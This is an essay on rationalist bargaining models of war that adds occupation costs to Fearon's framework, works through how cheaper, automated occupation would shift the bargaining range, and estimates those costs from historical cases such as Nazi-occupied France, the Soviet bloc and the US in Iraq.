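# Falling occupation costs and the bargaining range in rationalist models of war

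## War as a costly gamble and the deals that beat it

The bargaining model of war is the standard account in political science of why states fight. Scholars who use it treat war as a gamble that is costly for both sides, and ask why the two did not agree beforehand on terms that would have avoided the costs. One of these is the cost of holding and governing conquered land, which automation may greatly reduce. Whether that would make conquest more likely depends on how the costs of war help keep the peace, a question scholars usually use the model to answer.

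Most pairs of states never fight, including some with real quarrels, so a quarrel cannot be enough to produce a war. Lake and Wan (2025) make this argument in *Paradigm Shift* against an older approach, in which historians and political scientists explained wars mainly by motive, such as Hitler's desire for land or Saddam Hussein's desire for territory or prestige. They report that the bargaining view has displaced this approach in widely used textbooks, and that scholars now also apply it to civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, uses haggling over a used car to explain the bargaining model to military officers, and notes that many scholars and policymakers do not accept it.

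The political scientist James Fearon gave the model its usual form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts from the fact that war is wasteful in hindsight, whoever wins. If a war ends with A holding 60% of a disputed province, A and B could have drawn the same line before fighting, and each would have avoided its losses. Both know this in advance, so Fearon sets out to explain why rational sides ever fight.

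An attacker may have expected to gain more than it lost, but that doesn't explain why it fought, because a deal could still have given it more. The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose such a costly way to settle disputes.

### The range of deals

Suppose A and B both want a prize, such as a territory, whose whole value is 1. Under a peaceful deal A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, whoever wins. Fearon calls this a costly lottery. For a side that cares only about its average winnings, the lottery is worth:

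- to A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A
- to B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − c_B = 1 − p − c_B

A prefers a deal to war if x is more than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c_B. So both sides prefer every deal in this interval to fighting:

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This is the bargaining range. Since both costs are above zero, it runs from below p to above p and can't be empty.

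Subtracting one end of the bargaining range from the other gives its width as a share of the prize, W = c_A + c_B, which follows from Fearon's formula but isn't a separate result of his. The width doesn't depend on the odds p, so if A grows stronger, the range shifts in A's favour but stays as wide as before. This is the reasoning behind Lake and Wan's remark that power affects who gains more from a settlement and not how likely war is. The exception is when the formula puts one end of the range below 0 or above 1. With p = 0.9 and costs of 0.2 each, the upper end would be 1.1, but A can't get more than the whole prize, so the range stops at 1 and is 0.3 wide instead of 0.4.

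In Fearon's example, two people have to divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither will take less than $30, and in whole dollars every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. In the notation above, p = 0.5, both costs are 0.20, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.70, and W = 0.40. Both should settle even though each expects to come out $30 ahead by fighting.

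Each side's cost of war, c, is measured as a share of the prize. If war costs each side $20, c is 0.2 when the prize is $100 but only 0.02 when it is $1,000, and the width of the bargaining range, W, falls from 0.4 to 0.04. A more valuable prize therefore narrows the range just as a cheaper war does.

Which deal in the range they reach depends on who makes the offers. In Fearon's simplest version, A makes one demand and B either accepts it or fights. If A knows B's costs and the odds, it demands p + c_B, here $70, and B accepts because fighting would leave it no better off. They avoid war, and A takes all the savings from peace.

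This result also holds for any positive cost of war. With even odds and costs of 0.05 for each side, the bargaining range runs from 0.45 to 0.55. With costs of 0.001 each, it runs from 0.499 to 0.501, and A can still demand 0.501 because B has nothing to gain by refusing. The range shrinks to the single point x = p only when costs are exactly zero, and both sides are then indifferent between fighting and signing.

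Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reaches the same conclusion from a slightly different set-up, in which fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. War is worth p(1 − d) to A, so B can avoid it by offering A exactly that much. B then keeps 1 − p(1 − d), which is d more than the (1 − p)(1 − d) it would get by fighting. B therefore gets everything that peace saves and prefers conceding to fighting whenever d is above zero, no matter how large the concession.

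A narrow range therefore does not cause war by itself. If both sides know the odds and the costs, and can rely on each other to keep a deal, they settle inside a range of any width. Fearon suspects that a narrow range makes other causes of war worse, but those causes must be present.

### What the model assumes

There is one true value of p, and both sides know this, but they may disagree about what it is. Suppose A and B are each certain of winning. Each then values the $100 war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Fearon replies that two rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so they must disagree because one of them knows something the other doesn't. He grants that real analysts may simply read a complicated war differently, but attributes this to "bounded rationality", which is outside the strict model. This concession is significant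 because if private knowledge of military strength often mattered, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude from an opponent's stubbornness that it is stronger than they had thought, and Fearon knew of no clear instance of this.

The argument also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. If the sides dislike risk, the range is wider, and part of it remains even when war has no costs. For example (not from Fearon), if each side values a share of the prize at its square root, a quarter of the prize is worth one half, the same as an even chance of getting everything. Each side will therefore accept anything above a quarter, and the range runs from 0.25 to 0.75 at zero cost. If each side instead values a share at its square, it likes to gamble. Even if the costs of war subtract 0.20 from the value of fighting, each side needs about 55% of the prize to prefer a deal, so no split satisfies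 both. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such tastes, with Hitler as a possible exception.

The prize must also be divisible, or the bargaining range may contain no workable deal. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could have taken turns, but nobody seems to have proposed this. Still, Fearon thinks most disputes involve many issues, and that states can use money to balance a deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When leaders can't make such trades, Fearon mostly blames domestic politics, especially since the rise of nationalism.

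The last assumption is that each side is a single decision-maker who bears the costs of the war. This is the assumption most obviously at odds with real governments. *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, a Modern War Institute essay, traces every war to a society or its leaders ignoring the costs or being willing to bear them.

Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, point out that a leader may run fewer risks than the citizens do, or expect more glory. If A's leader in the $100 example pays none of the $20 and expects $25 worth of glory from fighting, that leader will accept nothing below $75. B will give up at most $70, so there is no bargaining range, even with full information and enforceable deals.

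They also show that having only two sides is a special case. If three countries have equal strength and resources, and any two can beat the third with little loss, no agreement is stable. Under any division, at least one country holds a third or more of the total, and the other two do better by attacking it together and splitting what it had.

### Why rational sides fight anyway

If the assumptions hold, two explanations remain. One is private information, when a side knows something about its own strength or costs that the other doesn't and has reason to misstate it. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which A is either strong, and wins a war with probability 3/4, or weak, and wins with probability 1/4. B thinks the two equally likely. If war costs each side 0.05 (they say only that the cost is small), B has to offer 0.70 to be sure of peace, because a strong A would demand that much.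 A weak A would pretend to be strong and take the same offer, so B would keep 0.30 either way. Going straight to war would give B 0.45 on average. By the same arithmetic, B does better still by offering 0.20, which a weak A accepts and a strong A rejects. That offer is worth 0.50 to B on average, but it carries an even chance of war.

A can't convince B that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak A would say the same thing. Sometimes A could prove its strength but gains more by keeping the proof secret. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon points out that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and that explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

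The other explanation is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one would later have reason to break it, and nobody can enforce it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The same problem arises when one side is growing stronger. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans later, but the promise would have been worthless because a stronger Russia could have demanded more. On this account, a declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. The size of the power shift needed to cause war depends on the cost of war, and Powell works out this condition in general form.

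Powell thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. If it were the only cause, learning about the opponent should lead to a deal. But in 1939 the British became more willing to fight Hitler as they grew surer of what he wanted. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote a few days before the war that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information, because after a few years the fighters know each other rather well.

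Fearon had allowed indivisible prizes as a further explanation for war, logically sound but seldom important. Powell argues that they are a commitment problem too. If the $100 can't be split, war is still worth only $30 to each side, while tossing a coin for the money is worth $50 to each, so the toss is better for both. But the loser of the toss has nothing and can still start a war worth $30 to it. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser can't then go to court. The same argument applies to sides that like to gamble, because they too would do better with a free lottery that has the same odds as the war. Jackson and Morelli accept the point about lotteries. Powell's argument seems right, but it changes the label more than the practical problem, since a government in a dispute over an indivisible holy site still needs someone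 to enforce the coin toss.

Neither explanation can be used to predict when a particular war will start. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war comes close to explaining why a coin came up heads. The model can still show how a change in the odds or the costs alters the room for a deal.

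So far each side's cost has been a single number. For A, c_A includes the munitions used and lives lost in fighting, as well as the garrisons, police and administrators A will need if it wins. The costs of fighting and occupation can change independently. Suppose fighting stays as expensive as before, but ruling the conquered becomes cheap. How much does the bargaining range shrink, and how much harder does it become to find or trust a deal within the remaining range?

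## What an occupation cost is and where it enters the model

Both sides bear the costs of fighting, whoever wins. Only the winner bears the cost of an occupation, so in the model it reduces the value of winning. Suppose A conquers a province that yields $10 billion a year, and has to spend $4 billion a year on garrisons, police and administrators. Victory is then worth only 60% of what the province yields.

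Fearon's model has no separate term for occupation, but his cost term, c, can include it. Because c is relative to what a side could gain, it is large for two states that see little to gain from beating each other, even if neither expects much damage. An occupation that uses up most of the value of a conquest also makes c large. A reader who takes c to mean only the cost of battle may overlook the cost of occupation.

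In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) criticises bargaining theory for ignoring the costs of governing after a war, which he thinks contributed to the Iraq War of 2003. In a later post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he argued that the Bush administration had judged the war's likely effectiveness only by whether it would remove Saddam Hussein, and had not considered what governing Iraq would cost. He suspected this was deliberate, since a realistic estimate would have greatly reduced public support for the war.

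### Splitting the cost of war

Let f_A and f_B be what each side loses by fighting, whoever wins. Let k_A and k_B be the fraction of the prize that each would have to spend, if it won, to hold and run what it had taken. A winning A keeps 1 − k_A, and a winning B keeps 1 − k_B. War is then worth:

- to A: p(1 − k_A) − f_A
- to B: (1 − p)(1 − k_B) − f_B

Suppose for now that only conquest brings occupation costs, so that a share gained by agreement is worth its full value. The bargaining range still runs from A's war value up to 1 minus B's war value:

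p − f_A − p·k_A < x < p + f_B + (1 − p)·k_B

and its width is:

W = f_A + f_B + p·k_A + (1 − p)·k_B

Fearon doesn't give these formulas, but they follow from his model by replacing c_A with f_A + p·k_A and c_B with f_B + (1 − p)·k_B. Each side's occupation cost is multiplied by its probability of winning because a side that loses doesn't incur it.

Take even odds (p = 0.5), fighting costs of 0.05 for each side, and the same occupation cost k for both. As k falls, the range closes in from both ends:

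| Occupation cost k | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

At k = 0.40, occupation costs account for four fifths of the width of the bargaining range. At k = 0, only the fighting costs remain, and they are enough for a range to exist.

A fall in occupation costs matters more to a side that expects to win. When k falls from 0.40 to 0, the least A will accept rises by 0.36 if p = 0.9 (from 0.49 to 0.85), compared with 0.20 if p = 0.5.

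The two sides' costs need not fall together. If A automates its garrisons and B doesn't, so that k_A = 0.05 and k_B = 0.40, the range at even odds runs from 0.425 to 0.75. A now insists on more, but the most B will concede hasn't changed, because it depends on B's own costs. The width W now also depends on the odds. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.805 to 0.99, and W falls from 0.325 to 0.185. B is now unlikely to win and bear its high occupation cost, so a settlement saves less.

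In many wars of conquest the prize is land that B already governs, so B may not need an occupation to keep it. With k_B = 0, lowering k_A from 0.40 to 0 shrinks the bargaining range from 0.25–0.55 to 0.45–0.55. The width falls by 0.20, half as much as when both sides' occupation costs fall from 0.40 to 0.

### A new demand

Suppose A holds 0.35 of the prize and B holds 0.65, and this division continues unless they agree on another or one of them attacks. At k = 0.40, war is worth 0.25 to A, which is less than A already holds, so B can ignore any threat by A to fight for more. At k = 0.05, war is worth 0.425 to A, so A will fight unless it gets at least another 0.075. At k = 0.20, war is worth exactly what A already holds, so A prefers war to its current share only when k is below 0.20.

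B would rather meet the new demand than fight. At k = 0.05, war is worth 0.425 to B, so B would give up as much as 0.225 of its 0.65 to avoid it. Both sides prefer any deal that leaves A with between 0.425 and 0.575 to war. The first effect of a lower occupation cost is therefore that B has to concede more to keep the peace. Whether the narrower range also makes war more likely depends on the other obstacles to a deal.

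At the other extreme, occupation can cost A more than victory is worth. With even odds and f_A = 0.05, war has a negative expected value for A once k_A is above 0.90, so A wouldn't attack even if it held none of the prize. If k_A is above 1, A would rather withdraw after winning than occupy. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, gives the example of Israel, which he thinks could have conquered the neighbours it fought, but would then have had to administer large Arab populations. Israel instead won wars with limited aims, and its enemies survived to fight again.

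A's decision whether to fight depends on the occupation cost it expects, so a government that wrongly believes this cost has become low will make the same demands as one that is right. Suppose A believes that k is 0.05 when it is really 0.40. It will reject a share of 0.35 and risk a war that is worth only 0.25 to it. Lake's account of Iraq resembles this example, although he doesn't put numbers on it.

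Occupation can also fail. In *To Dictate the Peace*, Marcum (2015) asks why some states win a war and then lose the occupation, and contrasts the American failure in Iraq from 2003 to 2008 with the Allied success in France from 1815 to 1818. The single number k can include this risk. If an occupation costs 20% of the prize and has a one in four chance of failing and leaving the winner with nothing, victory is worth 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, so k is 0.45. Reducing the cost of occupation to zero would lower k only to 0.25, unless it also made failure less likely.

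### Conquest and coercion

A can also fight for something that it doesn't need to occupy. Gartzke distinguishes conquest, taking land or property or subjugating people, from coercion, making others do what one wants without controlling them directly. A mugger who demands money is using coercion, even if the victim gets hurt, as long as the victim decides whether to hand it over. If the mugger knocks the victim out and goes through their pockets, that is conquest. Conquest works best for things that can change hands, such as territory, while a change of policy needs at least the nominal consent of the people who have to carry it out. In the first Gulf War, bombing wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces, but as long as the American-led coalition relied on coercion, only he could decide to leave Kuwait.

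The occupation cost k_A belongs in the formula only if A would have to hold what it won. If A fights to make B drop a policy, and a defeated B would drop it and go on governing itself, k_A is already close to zero, so cheaper garrisons would barely change the bargaining range. Gartzke and Rohner (2010), in *To conquer or compel*, use a formal model to argue that high-income states fight less often for territory and more often to impose their preferred policies on others. If they are right, the states best able to automate an occupation are now mostly in disputes where doing so would affect the bargaining range least.

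Gartzke attributes the move away from territorial conquest to changes in both the cost and the value of occupation. He suggests that ancient Rome might have conquered all of Eurasia with modern weapons, but that it would have needed an industrial economy to make them, and such economies gain more from trade than from conquest. Since k is the cost of occupation as a fraction of the prize's value, it rises when land loses value. A garrison that costs $40 billion takes 40% of the value of a province worth $100 billion, but 80% if the province is worth $50 billion. Automation could make the garrison cheaper, but it wouldn't by itself make the province more valuable.

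A winner may also be able to get most of what it wants through a local ruler. Gartzke notes that when suppressing populations took too much labour, it became efficient to leave this work to local dictators. Suppose that either side, if it won, could get 70% of the value of the prize in this way. It would never choose an occupation that cost more than 0.30, so the range would already be 0.40 wide, and a fall in k from 0.40 to 0.30 would not change it. Direct rule would replace the local dictator only if k fell below 0.30.

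### Land that costs the same to govern either way

The formula for W assumes that A can cheaply govern land it gets by treaty. This may be false. The people of a province don't necessarily accept a foreign government because their own government signed a treaty, so A may need as many police there as if it had invaded.

Suppose, then, that land costs k to govern whoever holds it and however they got it. A deal is worth x(1 − k_A) to A and (1 − x)(1 − k_B) to B, while their war values stay the same. A now prefers a deal to war if

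x(1 − k_A) > p(1 − k_A) − f_A

Dividing by 1 − k_A gives x > p − f_A/(1 − k_A). The same steps for B give x < p + f_B/(1 − k_B), and the width is

W = f_A/(1 − k_A) + f_B/(1 − k_B)

In the running example, the range now goes from 0.417 to 0.583 at k = 0.40, a width of 0.167. The width is 0.105 at k = 0.05 and 0.10 at k = 0. Most of the earlier narrowing disappears because peace no longer saves anyone the cost of governing. At k = 0.40, the land is worth 0.60 after that cost, and war would destroy 0.10, or a sixth of that value. At k = 0, the land is worth 1, and war would destroy a tenth of it. A lower occupation cost still narrows the range a little, as any increase in the value of the prize would.

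The fall in k also doesn't create the demand described earlier. If A holds 0.35, it is already dissatisfied at k = 0.40, because the least it will accept is 0.417. That minimum rises only to 0.45 as k falls to zero.

Real cases probably lie between the two formulas. If conquered land costs 40% of its value to govern and ceded land costs 20%, the range runs from about 0.31 to 0.69, a width of 0.375. Coe's argument in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) is close to this case. He proposes that the economic conflict between two states depends on the benefits and costs of transferring wealth from one economy to the other, by whatever means. If extracting wealth from another country is expensive under a treaty as well as after a war, cheaper extraction gives states more to quarrel over and also makes war a better way to settle the quarrel.

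B may be able to avoid the problem by paying A in money or goods. Suppose B can govern the land at no extra cost, while A would have to spend 40% of its value. B can keep the land and pay A something each year, which restores the bargaining range of 0.25 to 0.55. Both sides gain because the land stays with the side that can govern it more cheaply. But if machines let A govern as cheaply as B, paying A to stay out saves only the costs of fighting.

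### Buying, threatening or attacking

*Annexation or Conquest?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also assumes that land is worth the same to an empire however it acquires it. In the model, Rome wants a country ruled by barbarians. It can pay the rulers to join the empire, send an army so large that they surrender without a fight, or attack with a smaller army, which costs less but may lose. Rome chooses the option with the highest expected value.

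Rome's choice to buy, threaten or attack depends on two ratios. The first, r, is the country's value to Rome divided by its value to the present rulers. The second, e, is how much fighting strength Rome gets for its money compared with the defenders. Rome buys only if r is above 1 (otherwise it can't pay the rulers enough and still gain) and e is below 1. It threatens if e is at least 1 and r × e is at least 2. When neither is best, it attacks, and wins with probability r × e/2.

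The paper doesn't separate out the cost of governing, but a lower cost would raise r. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that the country would be worth 1.5 times as much to Rome as to its rulers if Rome could govern it for nothing, and that e, the effectiveness of Rome's army, is also 1.5. If governing takes 40% of the value, r is 0.9, and Rome attacks with about a two in three chance of winning. If governing takes 5%, r is 1.425, and Rome sends a large enough army to make the rulers surrender. With a less effective army, at e = 0.8, Rome attacks with a 36% chance of winning if the cost is 40%, and buys the country if it is 5%. In both examples, the lower cost prevents fighting but ends the country's independence.

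In this model, Rome can't take half the country or combine a payment with a threat, so some of its attacks are wars that Fearon's bargainers would have avoided. The paper mentions bargaining as a possible extension and sets aside whether the two sides would keep their promises. Its historical examples fit the theory well. Rome paid client kings on its frontiers, and Nazi Germany took Austria by threat but had to attack Poland. But these examples don't really test the theory, because the paper often infers the two ratios from the choices those ratios are supposed to explain.

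### A worse defeat

In the model so far, a defeated B loses only the prize and its fighting costs, which may understate its losses. An occupier that needs workers and taxpayers has some reason to keep the conquered population alive and fairly content, but one that relies on machines instead may not.

Gartzke points out that a conqueror can take land without its people, by evicting or murdering them. He also argues that if machines can make machines, military power will depend much less on labour, and rulers will have less reason to cultivate the loyalty of their populations. He calls this highly speculative and mainly has in mind rulers and their own citizens, but a conqueror seems unlikely to care more about the loyalty of foreigners.

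Suppose defeat costs B an extra loss L, measured as a share of the prize like the other costs. War is now worth (1 − p)(1 − k_B) − f_B − p·L to B. Nothing has changed for A. If deals spare B this loss, the most B will concede rises by p·L, and so does the width:

W = f_A + f_B + p·k_A + (1 − p)·k_B + p·L

With even odds, k = 0.05 and L = 0.70, the range runs from 0.425 to 0.925. When occupation cost 0.40 and there was no extra loss, it ran from 0.25 to 0.75. The width is 0.50 in both cases, but both ends have moved against B by 0.175. Someone who looked only at the width could conclude that nothing had changed, or even that peace had become safer, when B's position had become much worse. If L is 0.85 or more, B would give up the whole prize to avoid a war.

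Automation might also make L smaller. Gartzke notes that victors have sometimes driven out or brutalised populations to weaken an enemy that might recover and fight again. If armies come to depend on factories instead of people, a victor can destroy the factories and has less reason to harm the population. He doesn't say which effect would be larger, and it can't be derived from the algebra.

The wider range also depends on what happens to the people on land that B cedes in a deal. If A treats them as it would treat a conquered population, ceding a share x lowers B's payoff by an extra x·L. The most B will concede is then p + [f_B + (1 − p)·k_B]/(1 + L). With the same numbers, that is about 0.544, and the range is 0.119 wide, compared with 0.15 if L were zero. Ceding land therefore doesn't protect the people who live on it unless they can leave first or A can be trusted to leave them alone.

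## What past conquests cost to hold

Occupiers seldom record what they took from a country and what they spent holding it in the same accounts. Estimates of k therefore have to come from research on other questions, mainly whether conquest pays. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) asks whether the occupied economy yielded more than it cost to control, which is nearly the same as asking whether k is below 1. He leaves out the cost of winning the war, any sanctions other states impose and the strategic value of the land.

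### Occupied industrial countries

Liberman found that a ruthless occupier could suppress resistance in a modern country and extract a large surplus. When he wrote, many scholars assumed that nationalism had made such countries too expensive to rule, because the population would strike, sabotage and work slowly, and the occupier would spend its gains on suppressing it. He checked this against five occupations: Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945, western Europe under the Nazis, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. Conquest didn't pay in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation because, he argues, the occupiers were not ruthless enough.

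To keep factories running, an occupier must not only repress resistance but also get the conquered to keep working and their officials to keep administering. Liberman argues that economic development makes this cooperation easier to compel. Most people in an industrial society need wages to eat, unlike farmers, who can feed themselves, so whoever controls the jobs and the food can force them to work by threatening them with starvation.

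Occupied France gives an idea of how much an occupier can take this way. In *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008) count France's payments to Nazi Germany among the largest international transfers and estimate that they required a severe cut in French consumption. The reparations Germany paid between 1923 and 1931 came to 83% of one year's German GDP, and France's collaborationist Vichy government paid much more, much faster (Wilson Quarterly 2008, summarising the paper). Occhino and colleagues think this was probably the most an occupier can extract while leaving a state intact. Keeping a French government in place also saved Germany the work of raising the money itself.

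Liberman considers it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half as much, economically, as a committed ally. As an estimate of k, that suggests 0.5 or less. But the comparison is with what an ally would contribute, which is less than everything the country produces.

For many possible targets, 0.5 is probably too low. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, agrees with Liberman that resistance isn't automatic but objects to his choice of cases. Liberman includes only territory that an occupier held firmly enough to start extracting wealth. This leaves out countries that fought hard enough to prevent it, such as Vietnam from 1946 to 1975 or Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. France fell quickly in 1940, and the same factors may have made it easy to exploit. Brooks doubts that the Nazis would have found Britain as manageable.

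Conquerors tend to avoid hard targets, so Liberman's cases may represent the conquests that states attempt fairly well. But they are a poor guide to the conquests that high occupation costs have so far deterred, which matter most if those costs fall.

The Soviet empire is Liberman's only case from after 1945, and his weakest. The Soviets took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but little from the other countries they occupied. Liberman thinks they controlled the region cheaply, because workers seldom went on strike and Soviet troops had to intervene on a large scale only three times. Brooks replies that people may have stayed quiet because so many troops were already there, or because Moscow subsidised them. A RAND study he cites put the cost of the whole Soviet empire at up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64% of that, or about 1.9% of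 national product. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier still put the subsidies at $17 billion a year.

Some of this disagreement is about what to count. A Soviet division stationed in Hungary counts toward k if it was there to prevent an uprising but not if it was there to fight NATO, and the same division could do both. Depending on how one divides the garrisons between these two purposes, k for eastern Europe could have been modest or well above 1.

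### Wealth that conquest destroys

Brooks argues more broadly that a conqueror can now take less from the most advanced economies, even if nobody resists. Much of their wealth depends on skilled people, and those with the most valuable skills often have the best chance of leaving. An occupier can ship home food stocks, machinery and some experts, as the Soviets did with many German scientists after 1945, but it can't move a whole workforce. Investors are less willing to back risky ventures under a foreign ruler who may confiscate the profits. Skilled work is also harder to supervise, because a foreman can see whether a labourer is digging but can't easily see whether an engineer is thinking about a problem. Closer supervision may reduce the innovation that made the economy valuable.

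Production is also more spread out across countries. A conqueror might once have captured nearly everything needed to build a car, but now the engine may come from one country and the transmission from another. A conqueror that captures only the transmission factory has to make or buy the other parts. It could sell transmissions to the carmaker instead, but a carmaker worried about sanctions, bombing or confiscation will look for another supplier. Money can leave before a conqueror seizes it. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in August 1990, the cash had already been transferred out electronically.

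Brooks doesn't think any one of these effects is decisive, and he limits the claim to highly advanced countries. He also argues mostly by deduction, since no one had conquered such an economy after 1945.

Brooks rejects one popular version of the argument. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had suggested that an occupier would have to ban personal computers, photocopiers and foreign travel to keep control, and would wreck a modern economy by doing so. Brooks is persuaded by Liberman's answer that video cameras, miniature microphones and computerised records help the police more than they help dissidents.

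The losses Brooks describes belong in k even though the occupier doesn't spend them. Suppose, for illustration, that conquest cuts a territory's yield to 60% of its former value, and that garrisons and police cost 20% of that former value. The winner keeps 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, so k is 0.60. In an economy like this, even if the garrisons and police cost nothing, k would fall only to 0.40, a reduction of one third.

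### The oil of the Persian Gulf

Most of Brooks's objections don't apply to oil, which stays in the ground when people flee. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why powerful states no longer conquer even countries whose wealth is easy to extract. They argue that the conqueror's economic productivity has two opposite effects. A productive state needs fewer soldiers and machines to conquer a given territory, but gives up more by diverting each of them from other work. Which effect is larger depends on where investment in innovation goes. Since at least 1950, most of it has gone into civilian technology, so rising productivity should have increased the value of what a soldier could produce at home by more than it reduced the number of soldiers needed.

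They test this on hypothetical conquests of the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves by the United States and by Iraq, two countries with very different productivity. They use cost analyses of comparable wars to put bounds on the profits. The works they cite include several accounts of American spending in Iraq and Afghanistan and a book on the economic consequences of the Iran–Iraq War. They find both effects, but on balance higher productivity reduces the profits from conquest enough to make it generally unprofitable for today's most productive states.

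In a hypothetical example, a productive state needs half as many soldiers and machines as a poorer one, but each costs it four times as much in forgone uses. The same conquest therefore costs it 0.5 × 4 = 2 times as much. The result would reverse if innovation made soldiers or their replacements more effective faster than it made other work more valuable.

Coe and Markowitz study the overall profit from conquest, so their result doesn't separate k from the cost of fighting. A conquest can lose money because the invasion is expensive, even if the territory is cheap to hold. Other states can also force a conqueror out before it profits. In reality Iraq took only Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove it out within months.

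### Invading Iraq and holding it

American spending in Iraq gives a rough way to separate the cost of fighting from the cost of holding. *The Cost of Iraq, Afghanistan, and Other Global War on Terror Operations* (Belasco 2014), a Congressional Research Service report, puts war funding for Iraq at $814.6 billion up to fiscal year 2014. Only $51.0 billion of this was for fiscal year 2003 (October 2002 to September 2003), which included the build-up, the invasion and the first months of occupation. Even if all of that counts as the cost of the invasion, 94% of the funding came later. Funding peaked at $143.9 billion in 2008, five years after the invasion.

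In Afghanistan, an even smaller share of the funding came early, with $22.8 billion of the $685.6 billion total, or 3%, provided up to September 2002, nine months after the initial defeat of the Taliban. The cost of governing Iraq, which Lake accuses the Bush administration of ignoring, was thus part of a much larger expense than the invasion.

Spending after an invasion covers more than the cost of holding the country. Belasco's totals include battles against insurgents and new weapons that the Pentagon bought under a broad definition of war costs, and the Afghan figure also covers operations in places such as the Philippines and Djibouti. But the totals leave out disability benefits for veterans. Aid and diplomacy accounted for only 6% of the money for Iraq, so a conqueror that rebuilt nothing would have saved little unless it could also have managed with fewer troops.

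To turn this spending into a rough value of k, one has to assume how much an occupier could have taken from Iraq. Suppose it was $50 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration:

- average war funding for Iraq in fiscal years 2004 to 2011: $731 billion / 8 = about $91 billion a year
- assumed yield: $50 billion a year
- k: 91 / 50 = 1.82

Not all of this money paid for holding Iraq, and the United States wasn't trying to make a profit there, so the estimate of 1.82 could easily be wrong by half. But even half of it, 0.91, is above the 0.90 at which an attacker in the running example stops gaining from war. For the same spending to give a k of 0.40, Iraq would have had to yield about $228 billion a year.

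Since a winner can withdraw, any k above 1 has the same effect on bargaining as a k of exactly 1. If k starts at 1.82, cutting holding costs by up to 45% doesn't affect bargaining. Costs would have to fall by 78% to bring k down to 0.40, where the running example starts, and by 97% to reach 0.05. For a conqueror whose k is already below 1, even a small fall in holding costs makes war more attractive.

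### Soldiers per thousand inhabitants

Military planners have measured the burden of occupation by counting soldiers. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argues that the force needed to keep order depends on the number of inhabitants and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas, because most of the force's work is protecting and controlling the population. He counted soldiers and police together in several past operations.

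Belasco's figures imply that the United States spent roughly $900,000 per soldier in Iraq in fiscal year 2008, when it had between 147,000 and 165,000 troops there for most of the year. The last two columns below apply that rough price to Quinlivan's densities. The final column shows how much a territory would have to yield per inhabitant each year for this cost to be 40% of the yield.

| Operation | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants | Yearly cost per inhabitant | Yearly yield per inhabitant at which k = 0.40 |
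|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after 1945 | 2.2 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 | $5,100 | $12,800 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | $5,900 | $14,900 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | $18,000 | $45,000 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 | $18,000 | $45,000 |

These figures overstate what most occupiers would pay, since a local constable costs far less than an American soldier in Iraq. The differences between the rows are more informative. Holding a population like Malaya's takes about nine times as many personnel per inhabitant as holding one like Germany's after its surrender, so k could differ by that much between two equally rich territories. By the same reasoning, a thinly populated oilfield would be cheap to hold.

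The same troop density can also be enough in one place and too little in another. The American constabulary in Germany had one constable for every 450 civilians, or about 2.2 per 1,000, which was enough to keep public order and control the black market. The United Nations had the same density in Cambodia in the 1990s, but it had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing or protecting anyone. The Germans largely complied, whereas Cambodia still had armed factions.

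An occupier also has to maintain more soldiers than it has in place, because soldiers rotate home between tours. Those on six-month tours get two years at home if a fifth of the army is deployed, but only one year if a third is. Quinlivan estimated that holding a city of a million people with 10 soldiers per 1,000 residents could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions.

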